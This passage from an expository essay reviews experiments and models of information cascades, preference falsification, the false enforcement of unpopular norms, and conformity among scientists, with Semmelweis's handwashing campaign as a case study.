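March and Ziegelmeyer ran further experiments to find the cause. In one, they showed the watchers the other players' signals instead of their guesses, and people still abandoned strong evidence too readily. So part of the problem is that people weigh evidence badly, even when they don't have to infer it from others' guesses. The watchers in the first experiment also differed widely, dividing almost equally into people who learned well from others, people who conformed too much and people who dissented too much.

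This combination is awkward for a group. Its members keep mentioning weak evidence that might as well be ignored, and a well-informed member gives way when enough people disagree with her. In the theory, a well-informed person who decides late is one of the main things that can rescue a group from a wrong cascade.

### Copying when everyone can see the evidence

In *Learning Through Imitation* (2026), Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues tested what copying does when it cannot hide any information. The experiment had 606 students, most of them in groups of eight or four. Each group faced the same urn for 20 rounds. In every round, each student guessed the urn's colour and then drew a new ball, which matched that colour 60% of the time.

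In one version, students saw all the balls the group had drawn. In another, they also saw everyone's earlier guesses. The guesses added no evidence, since the balls behind them were already on the screen. A perfect reasoner would have counted the balls and ignored the guesses, but a student prone to herding might have been misled by them.

Students who could see other people's guesses as well as the balls gave the right answer about 5% more often than students who saw only the balls, and agreed with one another about 10% more. They mostly went by the balls, and relied heavily on the guesses only when the numbers of red and blue balls were close. In those cases 79% of them chose the colour that was ahead, compared with 73% of the other group. They seem to have used the guesses to check their own reading of the evidence.

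The gain is modest and rests on few students. Only 82 took part in the version without guesses, all of them online because of the pandemic, whereas half the sessions of the version with guesses took place in a laboratory. The researchers found no difference between those laboratory sessions and the online sessions of the same version, which is reassuring. An earlier experiment with groups of two, by Kirill Evdokimov and Umberto Garfagnini, found no significant benefit from seeing the other person's guesses, but there is less to learn from only one other person.

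Agranov and colleagues also hid each student's balls from the others. Students who saw their own balls and everyone's guesses did better than students who saw only their own balls, so copying was useful here too. But groups of eight did no better than groups of four, whereas larger groups did better when the balls were public. Extra members bring extra evidence, but most of it is wasted if the others see only their guesses.

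Hidden evidence is therefore a bigger problem in a cascade than copying. A committee member who says "I agree, though I did see some rust" copies the others' judgment but still tells them what he saw.

### Paying people to be right or to agree

In all these games, people earned money for their own accuracy. In *Information Cascades* (2001), Hung and Plott repeated Anderson and Holt's game under this rule, then ran it under two other pay rules. Players still received private signals and guessed in public one after another, so any change in their behaviour can be attributed to the pay.

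When players were paid for their individual accuracy, cascades appeared much as they had in 1997. According to figures in Goeree and colleagues' paper, 62% of these ten-player sequences ended in a cascade that nobody broke. Many players ignored their private signals because doing so was the best way to earn more.

Under the second rule, everyone's pay depended on whether the majority of guesses was right. Cascades became much rarer, which means players were using their own signals more. Under this rule, a player's guess affects her pay only by affecting the majority, so even a selfish player has a reason to share her evidence. Copying adds a vote but no information and may mislead later players, while guessing by her own ball adds both a vote and information. With nine players and balls that are right 70% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time if everyone guesses by their own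 ball, compared with roughly 75 to 84% in a cascade.

Cascades did not disappear completely, but some of the remaining ones may have been harmless. Once five of nine players have said red, the other four can't change the majority, so it no longer matters whether they copy.

The third rule paid players partly for being right, but more for matching the majority. Hung and Plott had in mind proceedings in which people have an incentive to write reports that agree with other people's. Substantial cascades formed, as one would expect. When Jonas draws a blue ball after Ruth has said red, he is undecided about the right answer, so even a small payment for agreeing will tip him towards red if he expects the others to follow Ruth. The cascade then begins with the second player instead of the third, and the whole group depends on Ruth's ball, so it is right 70% of the time.

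The rule also changes what it takes to break a cascade. Let c be the payment for being right and m the payment for matching the majority, and suppose that a player believes with probability π that the majority is wrong. If she can't change the majority by herself, she earns cπ on average by dissenting and m + c(1 − π) by going along. Dissent pays only if

c(2π − 1) > m

When m is zero, she should dissent whenever she thinks the majority is more likely wrong than right. When m is half of c, she should dissent only if she is more than 75% sure the majority is wrong. When m is larger than c, as it was under Hung and Plott's third rule, she would lose money by dissenting even if she were certain the majority was wrong, because 2π − 1 cannot exceed 1.

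### Fragile and stable agreement

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch wrote their paper mainly to explain why habits and opinions that seem universal can change suddenly. They argue that a cascade rests on very little information, and that the people in it know this. When Tess draws a blue ball and says red, she still thinks the urn has a 43% chance of being blue. The millionth player with a blue ball thinks the same, because nobody in between has added any information.

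A small piece of public evidence can therefore break even a very long cascade. Suppose the experimenter draws one extra ball, which is blue, and shows it to everyone. If the next player draws a blue ball, they put the chance of a blue urn at about 64% and say blue. If they draw a red ball, they still say red. Guesses reveal private signals again, so the group starts learning again.

In one of their calculations, each signal is right 75% of the time and a thousand people choose in turn. Without any public evidence, the group ends up in a correct cascade 81% of the time. This rises to 86% if an average of one extra signal becomes public somewhere along the line, and to 98% with ten. But weak public evidence released before anyone has chosen can make some people worse off, since it may lead the first few to ignore their own signals. Once a cascade has formed, everyone gains from more public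 evidence. Such news can move a crowd, as it did with oat bran. Early reports that it lowered cholesterol made it suddenly popular, a contrary study ended the fad, and a later one suggested that it was moderately effective after all.

Bikhchandani and colleagues also mention 84 maize growers in a New Mexico village, whom an anthropologist followed from 1945 to 1949. A hybrid seed yielded three times as much as the old one, and within two years 60% of the growers had adopted it. Two years later, only 3% still used it, because the villagers had decided it tasted worse. The consensus was fragile, but it is not a clear case of a cascade, because the growers had eaten the maize themselves, and people who can see how their choices turn out don't need to rely on one another's guesses.

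Penalties for dissent make agreement much harder to break. In the earlier red cascade, with one blue ball on public display, a player who draws a blue ball of her own is 64% sure that the majority is wrong, so she guesses blue. If players also receive a payment for matching the majority, worth half the payment for being right, she needs to be more than 75% sure, so she guesses red and her ball stays hidden. A second public blue ball would make her about 81% sure, and she would guess blue. If matching pays more than being right, no number of blue balls would persuade her to dissent unless she expected most of the others to change their guesses at the same time.

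Disapproval, ridicule and the risk to one's career can all work like the matching payment, and they may grow as a consensus spreads because more people can disapprove. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch likewise argue that an informational cascade is no sturdier after a million followers than after three, whereas conformity that rests on sanctions becomes more robust the longer it lasts. The 2021 survey applies this to medicine. Surgical fashions that come and go might be cascades among doctors who rely on what their colleagues do, but pressure to conform would tend to keep a practice in place.

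Outside the laboratory, nobody can see people's private signals, so it is hard to tell rational copying from social pressure by the agreement alone. Goeree and colleagues show that rational players with suitable signals could produce almost any sequence of choices in the urn game. How people respond to news is a better guide. If a widely accepted belief survives clear public evidence against it, ignorance of what others know probably isn't the reason it persists. Even this test is imperfect, since March and Ziegelmeyer's watchers gave up good evidence when four people disagreed with them, though they had nothing to fear from anyone.

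## The wine-tasting experiment: why doubters punish dissenters

Hung and Plott paid their players to match the majority, so the experimenters supplied the penalty for dissent. In ordinary groups, the penalty usually has to come from other members, who must scold the dissenter, mock her or leave her out. Doing so takes effort and may start a quarrel. People who sincerely hold a view have a reason to go to that trouble, but people who privately doubt it would seem better off letting the dissenter talk. If most members are doubters, one would expect the pressure to fade, and the consensus with it.

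### Kuran's thresholds

Kuran developed his theory of preference falsification to explain how a view that most people privately reject can keep their public support for years and then lose it almost overnight. In this theory, each person weighs the discomfort of pretending against the punishment or disapproval they would face for dissenting. Pretending is especially uncomfortable for people who object strongly, and each dissenter faces less punishment or disapproval as more people dissent. Everyone therefore has a threshold, the number of other open dissenters at which they would rather dissent too than keep pretending.

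Suppose that a lone dissenter suffers a penalty of 10 and that each additional dissenter reduces it by 1. A woman whose discomfort at pretending is 8.5 will keep quiet if only one other person dissents, because the penalty is still 9. With two others it drops to 8 and she speaks, so her threshold is two. If a new humiliation raises her discomfort to 9.5, her threshold falls to one.

This example is modelled on Kuran's own. In each of two villages of ten people, nine privately want to remove the headman. The tenth is loyal and will never oppose him.

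| Village | Thresholds | Open dissenters |
|---|---|---|
| East | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, never | 1 |
| East, after one threshold falls from 2 to 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, never | 9 |
| West | 0, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, never | 1 |
| West, after one threshold falls from 2 to 1 | 0, 1, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, never | 2 |

At first each village has one open dissenter, who would speak up even if she were alone. Then one villager in each place loses a little of his fear and joins her. In East, two dissenters bring out a third, three bring out a fourth, and soon the headman has only one supporter left. In West, nobody has a threshold of two, so the protest stops there. Neither visitors nor residents could have told the villages apart beforehand.

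In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran applied this reasoning to the East European revolutions of 1989. By hiding their dislike of their governments, people misled everyone, including themselves, about whether an uprising could succeed. In an earlier paper, first presented in March 1988 (Kuran, 1989), he had asked why an upheaval that looks inevitable afterwards surprises so many people when it comes. Thresholds provide a plausible answer, since people had been concealing the anger that later makes the upheaval look inevitable.

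The political scientist Susanne Lohmann gave a related explanation that emphasizes information more. As the blog essay *What Cascade Theories Don’t Tell Us* (2012) describes it, the first protesters show others how widespread the discontent is and what the state is really like, and those who join them reveal more. Both accounts are weakened by the fact that nobody can measure thresholds in advance, so almost any outcome is compatible with some set of them. This makes them less useful for predicting a revolution than for explaining why people fail to predict revolutions.

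Long silence may also change people's thresholds. According to Living Economics' *Private Truths and Public Lies*, a summary of Kuran's book, private opinion eventually turns against ideas people dare not express, because many people never come across them. A child who grows up in West without hearing anyone criticize the headman may become another villager whose threshold is "never".

The penalty for dissent is an assumption in the example. In a dictatorship, the police can impose much of that penalty. Students, scholars and committee members often fear one another even though no police punish them for dissenting.

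### A few believers among many doubters

In 2005 the sociologists Damon Centola, Robb Willer and Michael Macy suggested that doubters may supply the pressure themselves. Someone who conforms without conviction worries that others will see through her. Conforming more eagerly doesn't help much, because everyone knows that people conform to win approval. But criticising a dissenter makes her look sincere, because sincere believers do it too. That would give doubters a motive for false enforcement.

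Institutions have long worried about insincere conformity. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, mention an oath that University of California employees had to sign, declaring that they supported the constitution freely and "without any mental reservation". Psychologists have found that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies, so the fear of exposure is often exaggerated. Willer and colleagues also describe academics who pretend to admire an incomprehensible scholar. To hide their own confusion, these academics disparage colleagues who admit theirs, which gives the next confused reader more reason to pretend.

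Centola, Willer and Macy built a computer simulation of a population with a few true believers and a large majority of doubters. The believers always follow the norm and punish those who don't if enough of their neighbours are breaking it. Each doubter has a strength of conviction, s, and punishing anyone costs k. Let p be the pressure on a doubter, which is the share of her neighbours who are punishing dissent minus the share who are punishing conformity. In simplified form, her rules are:

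- conform if p > s
- conform and also punish dissenters if p > s + k

Suppose a doubter has eight neighbours, one of them a believer who punishes dissent. The pressure on her is one eighth, or 0.125. If her conviction is 0.05 and punishing costs 0.05, she both conforms and punishes. A second doubter who lives next to both of them now feels a pressure of 0.25, so she conforms and punishes too, even if her conviction is 0.15. Three people now punish dissent, but only one of them believes in the norm.

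If ten believers are among a thousand people who all watch one another, the pressure on each doubter is only about 0.01. That is too low to make even the most timid doubter punish anyone, so the pressure never grows. Centola and colleagues likewise found that an unpopular norm could not take over when everyone was connected to everyone else, but that it could establish itself locally and spread when people reacted only to their neighbours. Adding ties between distant people made such takeovers rarer, because those ties exposed people to the opinions of outsiders who still ignored the norm, which diluted the pressure from neighbours.

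Takeovers also fail when doubters have firm convictions or when punishing others is burdensome. The norm also collapsed when the researchers let conformists gradually come to believe in it, probably because sincere believers punish people only when they see the norm being broken. Once everyone conforms, the converts have no one to punish, so the pressure drops and the remaining doubters stop conforming. Insincere conformists keep up the pressure for longer because they still need to appear sincere.

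A simulation can show only that this might happen if people behaved as its rules assume. Experiments were still needed to test whether real people who conform go on to punish dissenters, and whether punishing them makes the conformers look sincere.

### Three cups of wine

Willer, Kuwabara and Macy began with 52 undergraduates at a large private university. To make them nervous about their taste, the researchers gave them a sham art test and told them all they had qualified for a "high art appreciation group". Each student then sat at a computer with three cups of non-alcoholic wine. All three came from the same bottle, but the researchers had added vinegar to the third.

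The students believed they were tasting with five other people in the room and would meet them for a discussion afterwards, but the others' answers came from the computer. Most of the invented tasters had supposedly taken a popular wine course. Four of them graded the wines before the student did, giving the first cup mostly As, the identical second cup mostly Ds, and the cup with vinegar Cs. After the student, a sixth taster, the lone deviant, gave the first two cups the same top grade and the cup with vinegar a C.

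In the second part, each student graded the other five people's skill as wine tasters. A random half of the students believed their grades would be anonymous. The others believed that everybody would see their grades and that they had to go first, so they couldn't base their grades on anyone else's.

The computer lost one student's data. Of the other 51 students, 27 (53%) rated the second cup below the first, and three of these rated it below the vinegar. Thirteen rated the first two cups equally and 11 preferred the second. The 53% probably overstates the majority's influence, because people who taste the same wine twice often imagine a difference. If people are as likely to imagine that the first cup is better as that the second is, at least 11 of the 27 would have preferred the first cup anyway, and the majority's influence explains at most the other 16.

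Students who had gone along with the majority graded the other conformists' skill above the deviant's when the grades were public, but they graded the deviant higher when the grades were anonymous. Students who had not gone along didn't favour the conformists in either case.

This comparison rules out the simplest innocent explanation, that the majority had convinced the students. A student who had come to think the second wine was bad should have marked the deviant down in private too. When the students rated the wines, they didn't know whether their skill grades would be public, so expecting an audience for those grades can't have affected who conformed.

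The experiment does not establish why the conformists changed sides in public. A student who had just called the second wine poor would have looked foolish if she then praised the taster who called it excellent. She may have wanted only to avoid contradicting herself, not to prove her sincerity. In private, some students may have admired the deviant's courage more than his judgment of the wine. The researchers accept that admiration may have played a part, but argue that a student who tolerates dissent in private and punishes it in public is still enforcing falsely.

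Only 27 conformists were divided between the two conditions, so each comparison rests on roughly 13 people. If publicity made no difference, a pattern this strong would occur by chance a little less than 3% of the time. That is respectable evidence, but it would not be enough on its own.

An earlier pilot with 18 people shows one limit of the effect. The four tasters praised the vinegar and condemned the good wine, but participants still rated the good wine well above the vinegar, just as people do when they taste alone. They therefore had no false conformity to cover up. Asch's majorities did sway students about plain facts, but those students had to disagree with people sitting beside them, while the pilot's participants only had to disagree with opinions on a screen. When the pressure is mild, false enforcement probably requires people to be slightly unsure of their own doubts.

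### Praise for a nonsense text

The researchers repeated the test with 76 students at a large public university, using a text instead of wine. It came from an article that the physicist Alan Sokal had deliberately made unintelligible, as a hoax on academic journals. The students thought the author was a Harvard philosophy professor who had won a "genius grant". Sixteen graded it privately and gave it an average grade of 1.56 on a scale where an A is worth 4. The other 60 graded it publicly, after four invented readers had given it As and Bs, and their average was 2.73.

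A lone critic then gave the text Cs and Ds. The researchers had made him easy to dismiss by presenting him as a first-year student with mediocre grades who had never studied philosophy. When the students graded one another's ability in public, those who had praised the text graded the other admirers higher than the critic. In private they gave both about the same grade. The contrast was weaker than in the wine study, where conformists preferred the deviant in private, but grading in public again made them harsher towards the person who disagreed.

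Publicity also affected the students who had criticised the text themselves. They favoured the lone critic in private and even more in public, though they had no false conformity to disguise. People in general seem to become more partisan about their stated opinion when others are watching, and the wish to look consistent explains this at least as well as the theory does. Under either explanation, the dissenter hears public criticism from people who would have judged him more kindly in private.

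### How sincere enforcers look

False enforcement would have little point if onlookers saw through it. In a third study, Willer and colleagues asked 45 students to read Sokal's text and guess what another reader had privately thought of it. This reader, who was fictitious, had praised the text in a group discussion. Half the students learned that he had then rated a fellow admirer's competence at 8 out of 10 and a critic's at 3. The rest learned that he had given both a 5.

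The students guessed that the man who marked down the critic had privately rated the text 7.73 out of 10, compared with 6.31 for the man who treated the two alike. They were also less likely to suspect the first man of pretending. Their own opinion of the text made no difference to their guesses, so even students who thought it was rubbish did not assume he secretly agreed with them. Onlookers fooled this way will overestimate how many people truly hold the view, which adds to pluralistic ignorance.

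Other evidence suggests that people are less gullible. Children say "whoever smelt it dealt it", and a Chinese proverb holds that the one who shouts "catch the thief" is the thief. During China's Cultural Revolution, when people accused one another of disloyalty to Mao, militants compared some professed communists to radishes, red outside and white inside. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2017), in *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, argue that people's suspicion of an enforcer depends on whether anyone asked for his opinion.

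The researchers recruited 509 Americans online and told them about six new college students discussing whether to ban alcohol on campus. All six students filled in anonymous forms, and then five of them spoke against a ban. Before the sixth could speak, the administrator dropped that student's form, and everyone saw that he supported a ban. The administrator later announced that two forms had favoured a ban, so one of the five who had spoken against it had to be hiding his opinion. The exposed student muttered that he was fairly sure he knew who it was.

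In some versions of the story, the administrator then asked the students to evaluate one another's opinions. One of them, student 6, either called the exposed student's opinion "not valid at all" or said all the opinions were equally valid. In other versions, nobody asked, and student 6 suddenly attacked the exposed student in a loud voice. Participants rated from 1 to 10 how likely it was that student 6 had secretly supported the ban.

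| What student 6 did | Suspicion of student 6 |
|---|---|
| Condemned the dissenter when asked | 4.62 |
| Called all opinions equally valid when asked | 6.74 |
| Condemned the dissenter without being asked | 6.02 |
| Stayed silent when nobody asked | 4.77 |

When the administrator asked for opinions, the result agreed with Willer's third study. Someone who has to give an opinion can't pretend he missed the offence, so refusing to condemn it looks like sympathy. When nobody asks, he can safely say nothing, so if he attacks anyway, people wonder why. In the version with an unprompted attack, participants gave the four students who kept quiet an average of only 3.83.

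The suspicion also depended on the threat of exposure. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan told another 574 people a version of the story in which there was no muttered remark and the students had never met. The volunteer then scored 4.49, about the same as his silent companions. If he appealed to a principle while condemning the dissenter, he looked more sincere than if he had said nothing. So attacking a dissenter unasked is least convincing when people fear being accused themselves, which is when they have the most reason to do it.

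In a follow-up test, however, a student under the threat of exposure who interrupted just to say how much he was enjoying the orientation aroused even more suspicion than one who interrupted to condemn the dissenter. Some of the suspicion may therefore be a reaction to any odd outburst from someone who might have something to hide.

Kim and Zuckerman Sivan think that people are rarely asked directly for their opinion, and so may enforce norms less often than Willer's work suggests. But their participants only read a story and did not have to decide whether to condemn anyone. Accusations can continue even when everyone distrusts the accusers, as they did in the Cultural Revolution. One possible reason is that once most people are denouncing someone, anyone who stays silent stands out, as if they had been asked for their opinion and not given it.

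People are also often asked for their opinion in some of the places where a group most needs correction. Suppose a member of the bridge committee mentions the rust, and the chair asks each of the others what they think of her objection. A colleague with private doubts is then in the same position as Willer's wine tasters. He must either side with her or help to discourage her, and going by Kim and Zuckerman Sivan's results, the others will believe him if he discourages her.

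### A norm that outlived its supporters

Pressure to conform can keep a norm going even if nobody scolds or mocks anyone. *Social Conformity Under Evolving Private Preferences* (Duffy and Lafky, 2021) describes an experiment that used money to give people private preferences. The researchers divided 288 students at the University of California, Irvine, into 24 groups of 12. In each of 20 rounds, every student publicly chose X or Y. At first, everyone in a group privately preferred X. Then the students switched to preferring Y one at a time, until all 12 did.

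If k of the twelve students made the same choice, each of them earned

- $9 × k/12 if it was the option she privately preferred
- L × k/12 if it was not

where L was $3 in half the groups and $6.43 in the rest. The higher figure made it cheaper to go against one's own preference for the sake of agreement, so it created more pressure to conform.

If five students in a group with the higher L have come to prefer Y and all choose it, they earn $3.75 each, but any one of them could earn $4.29 by going back to X. If a sixth student joins them, choosing Y pays $4.50 and going back pays $3.75. An open minority therefore needs six students to sustain itself. With the lower L, four are enough.

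The students behaved roughly as this arithmetic predicts. Under weak pressure they chose against their own preference about 10% of the time, and under strong pressure between 24% and 31%. Strong pressure delayed change but then made it abrupt. Where preferences changed on a fixed schedule, groups under weak pressure took an average of six rounds for a quarter of their members to choose Y, and another four for everyone to do so. Under strong pressure, the groups that switched took 8.6 rounds to reach a quarter but only another 1.2 to finish. These figures come from a second run of the game, when the students had some practice. The sudden change after a long delay resembles the one in the village of East.

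All 12 groups under weak pressure eventually moved to Y, and so did 10 of the 12 under strong pressure. The other two almost always chose X through both runs, even after every member preferred Y. Each student in those groups was earning about $6.43 a round, when all of them could have earned $9.

Two groups are too few to say how often this happens. In related experiments, James Andreoni and two colleagues found more groups stuck in this way. David Smerdon and two colleagues found that bad norms lasted longer when people were unsure what others preferred. Duffy and Lafky also tested uncertainty, by making preferences change at random in half their groups. These groups took longer to switch, but only because preferences changed more slowly. When the number of converts was the same, uncertainty made no clear difference.

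Pluralistic ignorance can't explain why one of the two groups stayed stuck, because its members knew the schedule and could work out that all twelve preferred Y from the thirteenth round on. Correcting mistaken beliefs about one another would not have helped them. They needed several people to switch at once, because anyone who switched alone would have earned 75 cents.

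## Semmelweis and a model of scientists who want to conform

Duffy and Lafky's students could work out what they lost by sticking with X. Doctors and scientists often can't, because they learn how good an option is only if somebody tries it. If they all use the standard treatment to avoid standing out, nobody collects the evidence that might favour a different one. *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, by Weatherall and O'Connor, models this problem. Its main example is Ignaz Semmelweis, a Hungarian doctor in Vienna who made his staff wash their hands, saw deaths fall sharply and still failed to persuade most other doctors.

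### Childbed fever in Vienna

In the 1840s the Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics, the first staffed by doctors and medical students and the second by midwives. About 10% of the women in the first clinic died of childbed fever, an infection that follows birth, compared with 3 to 4% in the second. The day of the week decided which clinic admitted a woman, so the two groups of patients should have been similar.

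In March 1847 Semmelweis's colleague Jakob Kolletschka, a pathologist, died after a student cut him with a scalpel during an autopsy. Kolletschka's body showed the same damage as the bodies of the dead mothers. Semmelweis concluded that doctors were carrying "cadaverous particles" on their hands from the dissecting room to the women in labour. The pupil midwives did not attend autopsies. In mid-May he began making everyone in the first clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution.

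In *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology* (2022), Stang, Standl and Poole recalculated the first clinic's death rates from Semmelweis's tables.

| Period | Deaths per 100 women |
|---|---|
| July 1840 to October 1846 | 11.3 |
| November 1846 to March 1847 | 4.9 |
| April 1847 | 18.3 |
| May 1847, when washing began | 12.2 |
| June 1847 to February 1849 | 2.0 |

In 1848, the only full calendar year of washing, the rate was 1.3% in both clinics.

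Handwashing can't explain the low death figure for the winter of 1846–47, because nobody was washing yet. Semmelweis pointed out that another assistant had replaced him that winter, and that this man and his students rarely went to autopsies. Deaths rose again when Semmelweis came back. This fits his theory fairly well, though it implies that he had infected many of the women himself.

The records have other flaws. Some healthier women avoided the first clinic, which made it look worse than it was. But when many women fell ill, the first clinic moved them to other wards, and its tables left out those who died there. Semmelweis wrote that these mass transfers stopped once washing began. Stang and colleagues calculate that hidden transfers could explain the low death rate of 1848 only if another 360 women had died elsewhere, eight times the number of recorded deaths, which they consider unrealistic.

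### Why most doctors rejected his theory

Weatherall and O'Connor suggest that doctors held out partly because the doctors around them did. They accept that nobody can know this, and historians have several other explanations.

One is that the early evidence was much weaker than the table suggests. *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis* (Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson, 2025) recounts how a supporter published results in late 1847 that covered only the first seven months of washing. The death rate averaged 3.0%, raised partly by staff examining a woman with an infected cancer and then other patients without washing in between. The comparison was with the first five months of the year, when the rate was supposedly 5.6%. That figure probably comes from an error, since Semmelweis's table shows 912 births in February where 312 would fit the other months. With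 312 births, the rate becomes 7.8%.

Semmelweis's chief, Professor Klein, thought the fall from 5.6% to 3.0% was natural variation. Professor Levy in Copenhagen agreed, and doubted that the tiny amount of matter under a doctor's nails could kill anyone. The much better results for 1848 could have countered the first objection, but Semmelweis did not publish them until 1861. He left most of his critics unanswered for those 13 years, and the book in which he finally replied was long, self-promoting and rude about some of them.

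Strong prior beliefs also counted against him. Most doctors on the Continent blamed diseases like childbed fever on bad air, and Semmelweis claimed that decaying matter caused every single case. Accepting his account also meant admitting that doctors had killed thousands of women and that midwives were safer. Lynøe and colleagues contrast this with the quick success of the surgeon Joseph Lister, who sprayed antiseptic into the air above the wound. Lister's method suited the bad-air theory and drew attention away from surgeons' hands. But he published about 15 years later, after Louis Pasteur had argued that microbes cause disease, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of blame.

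Scholars disagree about how much Semmelweis was to blame for the rejection of his ideas. The philosopher Dana Tulodziecki argues in *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis* that he reasoned less well than his admirers think, which makes the rejection less puzzling. *Rediscovering Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818-1865)* instead attributes the rejection to a political fight within the university that turned his chief against him, and dismisses the story of his character flaws as a myth. Not everyone rejected his ideas. A medical journal's notice of January 1852, *Prophylaxis of Epidemic of Puerperal Fever*, called his evidence "overwhelming".

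None of these explanations requires doctors to care about agreeing with one another. A model can show what such a wish would add.

### A payoff for matching one's neighbours

Weatherall and O'Connor's model builds on one by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Each doctor in a network repeatedly chooses between an old treatment, A, and a new one, B. In most of the simulations, A works 50% of the time and B 55%, but the doctors don't know this. In each round, every doctor gives her preferred treatment to a few patients, then sees her own results and those of her neighbours, the doctors she is linked to.

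She learns by Bayes' rule, which here means keeping a tally of successes and failures for each treatment. The tallies start with small random numbers that represent her first impressions. If she begins with three successes and one failure for B, she expects it to work 75% of the time. If she then sees it work for two of five patients, her tally becomes five successes and four failures, and her estimate falls to 56%.

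Without social pressure, she would simply use whichever treatment had the higher estimate. Weatherall and O'Connor add a reward for matching her neighbours. If a of them used A in the last round and b of them used B, she values the two treatments at

- A: k(a − b) + her estimate for A
- B: k(b − a) + her estimate for B

where k measures how much she cares about conforming.

Suppose she has nine neighbours, all using the old treatment, and she expects A to work 50% of the time and B 55%. Then A is worth 9k + 0.50 to her and B is worth 0.55 − 9k. She switches only if

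0.55 − 9k > 0.50 + 9k

which means that k must be below about 0.0028. If one neighbour had already switched, the limit would rise to about 0.0036. At k = 0.003, then, she won't go first but will go second, much like the villagers in Kuran's example.

Suppose all ten doctors in a fully connected group have these estimates and k is 0.003. They all think the new treatment is better, but none of them uses it. As results for the old treatment come in, they grow more certain that it works half the time. Their estimate for the new treatment doesn't change, because no patient receives it. If it actually worked 90% of the time, or were useless, they would never find out.

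In this model the evidence is never produced, whereas in an information cascade people still receive private signals but don't pass them on, so the evidence exists and might still come out. Asking the doctors to share their data wouldn't help, because they already do.

### More conformity, fewer correct choices

Weatherall and O'Connor ran about 10,000 simulations at each setting, on random networks of ten doctors who each treated five patients a round. With no pressure to conform, 96% of groups settled on the better treatment and the rest on the worse one. Groups can settle on the worse treatment even without pressure, because doctors who have an unlucky start with the better one may all give it up. With conformity pressure at k = 0.0005, the figure was still 96%. At k = 0.1, only 55% of groups chose the better treatment, while 44% chose the worse one and 1% remained split.

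Scientists who acted alike also no longer reliably shared the same beliefs. At k = 0.1, everyone used the same treatment in 99% of runs, but only about 16% of groups also agreed about which treatment was better. An earlier version of the paper by Weatherall and O'Connor gives the 16% figure for k = 1, but the 99% figure matches the other results for k = 0.1.

A success rate of 55% is hardly better than tossing a coin. Weatherall and O'Connor suspected that strongly conformist groups were choosing almost at random, with members starting from random preferences and the larger faction winning largely regardless of the evidence. To test this, they added more treatments, only one of which was better than the rest.

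| Number of treatments | Groups choosing the best one at k = 0.5 | Chance of picking it at random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34% | 33% |
| 4 | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 19% | 20% |

Without pressure to conform, more than 88% of groups found the best of five options. Conformity is a bigger problem in fields with many rival ideas, because a conformist group with only two options will often pick the better one by luck and look competent.

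The harm was smaller when the better treatment was much better. If the doctor with nine neighbours expected B to work 70% of the time instead of 55%, she would be the first to use B at any k below about 0.011, four times the earlier limit.

The fall to 55% comes from a rather extreme setting, though. At k = 0.1, a doctor whose five neighbours all used the old treatment would stick with it even if she were practically certain that it never worked and the new one always did. Few real doctors are that conformist. The more worrying result is that when two treatments are nearly equal, very little pressure is enough to deter the first person from switching.

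The Vienna figures support the same point. Washing raised survival in the first clinic from 88.7% to 98.0%. A doctor who believed this, and whose nine colleagues all refused to wash, would join them only if k were above about 0.005. He would have to value conformity enough to accept about one extra death per hundred patients for each colleague he avoided contradicting. It seems more likely that most of the holdouts doubted the figures or the theory.

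The model also predicts that some doctors will accept a new practice privately but avoid it in public. Lynøe and colleagues describe nearly the opposite in Semmelweis's case, where many doctors in Europe took up chlorine washing but rejected his explanation for it. Social pressure may have affected what doctors said about the theory more than it affected their handwashing.

Charles Maitland, another of Weatherall and O'Connor's examples, fits better. He was physician to Lady Mary Wortley Montagu, who had learned in Turkey how to protect people from smallpox by scratching a little infected matter into the skin. Maitland had supervised the procedure on her son there and knew it worked, but back in England he hesitated to perform it in front of other doctors. Resistance weakened after Princess Caroline had two of her daughters treated in 1722, during an outbreak in London. Weatherall and O'Connor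 suggest it weakened partly because smallpox endangered people's own families, whereas a doctor who didn't wash his hands put only his patients at risk.

### Close-knit groups and influential people

The pattern of links between doctors matters a good deal once they want to conform. For example, two groups of six might be joined by a single link, with everyone in each group linked to everyone else in it. One group uses A and the other uses B. The doctor at the A end of the link sees good results from her one neighbour in the other group and correctly concludes that B is better. But five of her neighbours use A and only one uses B, so at the true success rates she switches only if k is below about 0.006. If she doesn't switch, she produces no results for B, so the rest of her group sees no evidence that it is better.

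With strong enough pressure, 25 to 50% of simulations on networks of this kind ended with the two halves permanently using different treatments. Such splits were also common in larger networks with many small cliques, as real social networks often have. Everyone in a clique can even know that B is better and still keep using A. This happens if each member has a link to the outside, and so sees the evidence, but has more links within the clique.

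Doctors arranged in a ring, where each has only two neighbours, did much better. At k = 0.1, the doctors in 87% of rings chose the better treatment. A doctor on the border between a stretch using A and a stretch using B has one neighbour using each treatment. The pressures to conform cancel out and she can go by the evidence, so the better treatment tends to spread along the ring.

Adding one person who is linked to everybody in the ring cut the success rate to 57%. She has the most influence but is also under the most pressure. Princess Caroline had the influence without much of the pressure, a combination the model doesn't allow for. In the related model in *Opinion Dynamics and Wisdom under Conformity* (Buechel, Hellmann and Klößner, 2014), people who conform in what they say have less influence on the group's eventual opinion. A well-connected person who adjusts to her audience may therefore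 lose some of the influence her position gives her.

### When conforming helps a group find the truth

The philosopher Kevin Zollman found in *Social structure and the effects of conformity* (2010) that conformity makes people more reliable in some circumstances. As Weatherall and O'Connor describe his model, everyone receives one private signal at the start and states an opinion based on it. In later rounds, each person adopts the opinion that most of her neighbours hold.

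This works for the same reason as Condorcet's jury theorem. Everyone speaks once before anyone copies, so the first round reveals independent evidence, and conforming is a crude way of counting it. But in the urn game, copying begins before most players have revealed their evidence.

The result depends on the first opinions being better than chance. If nine people who all know one another are each right only 40% of the time, siding with the majority leaves them right about 27% of the time. Weatherall and O'Connor don't assume in their model that people start out well informed. They think this suits cases like hand washing, where a successful new practice appears and some people are sceptical at first. They also point out that people in Zollman's model can pool their evidence only by siding with the majority. Doctors who can read one another's results have less to gain from copying one another's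 conclusions.

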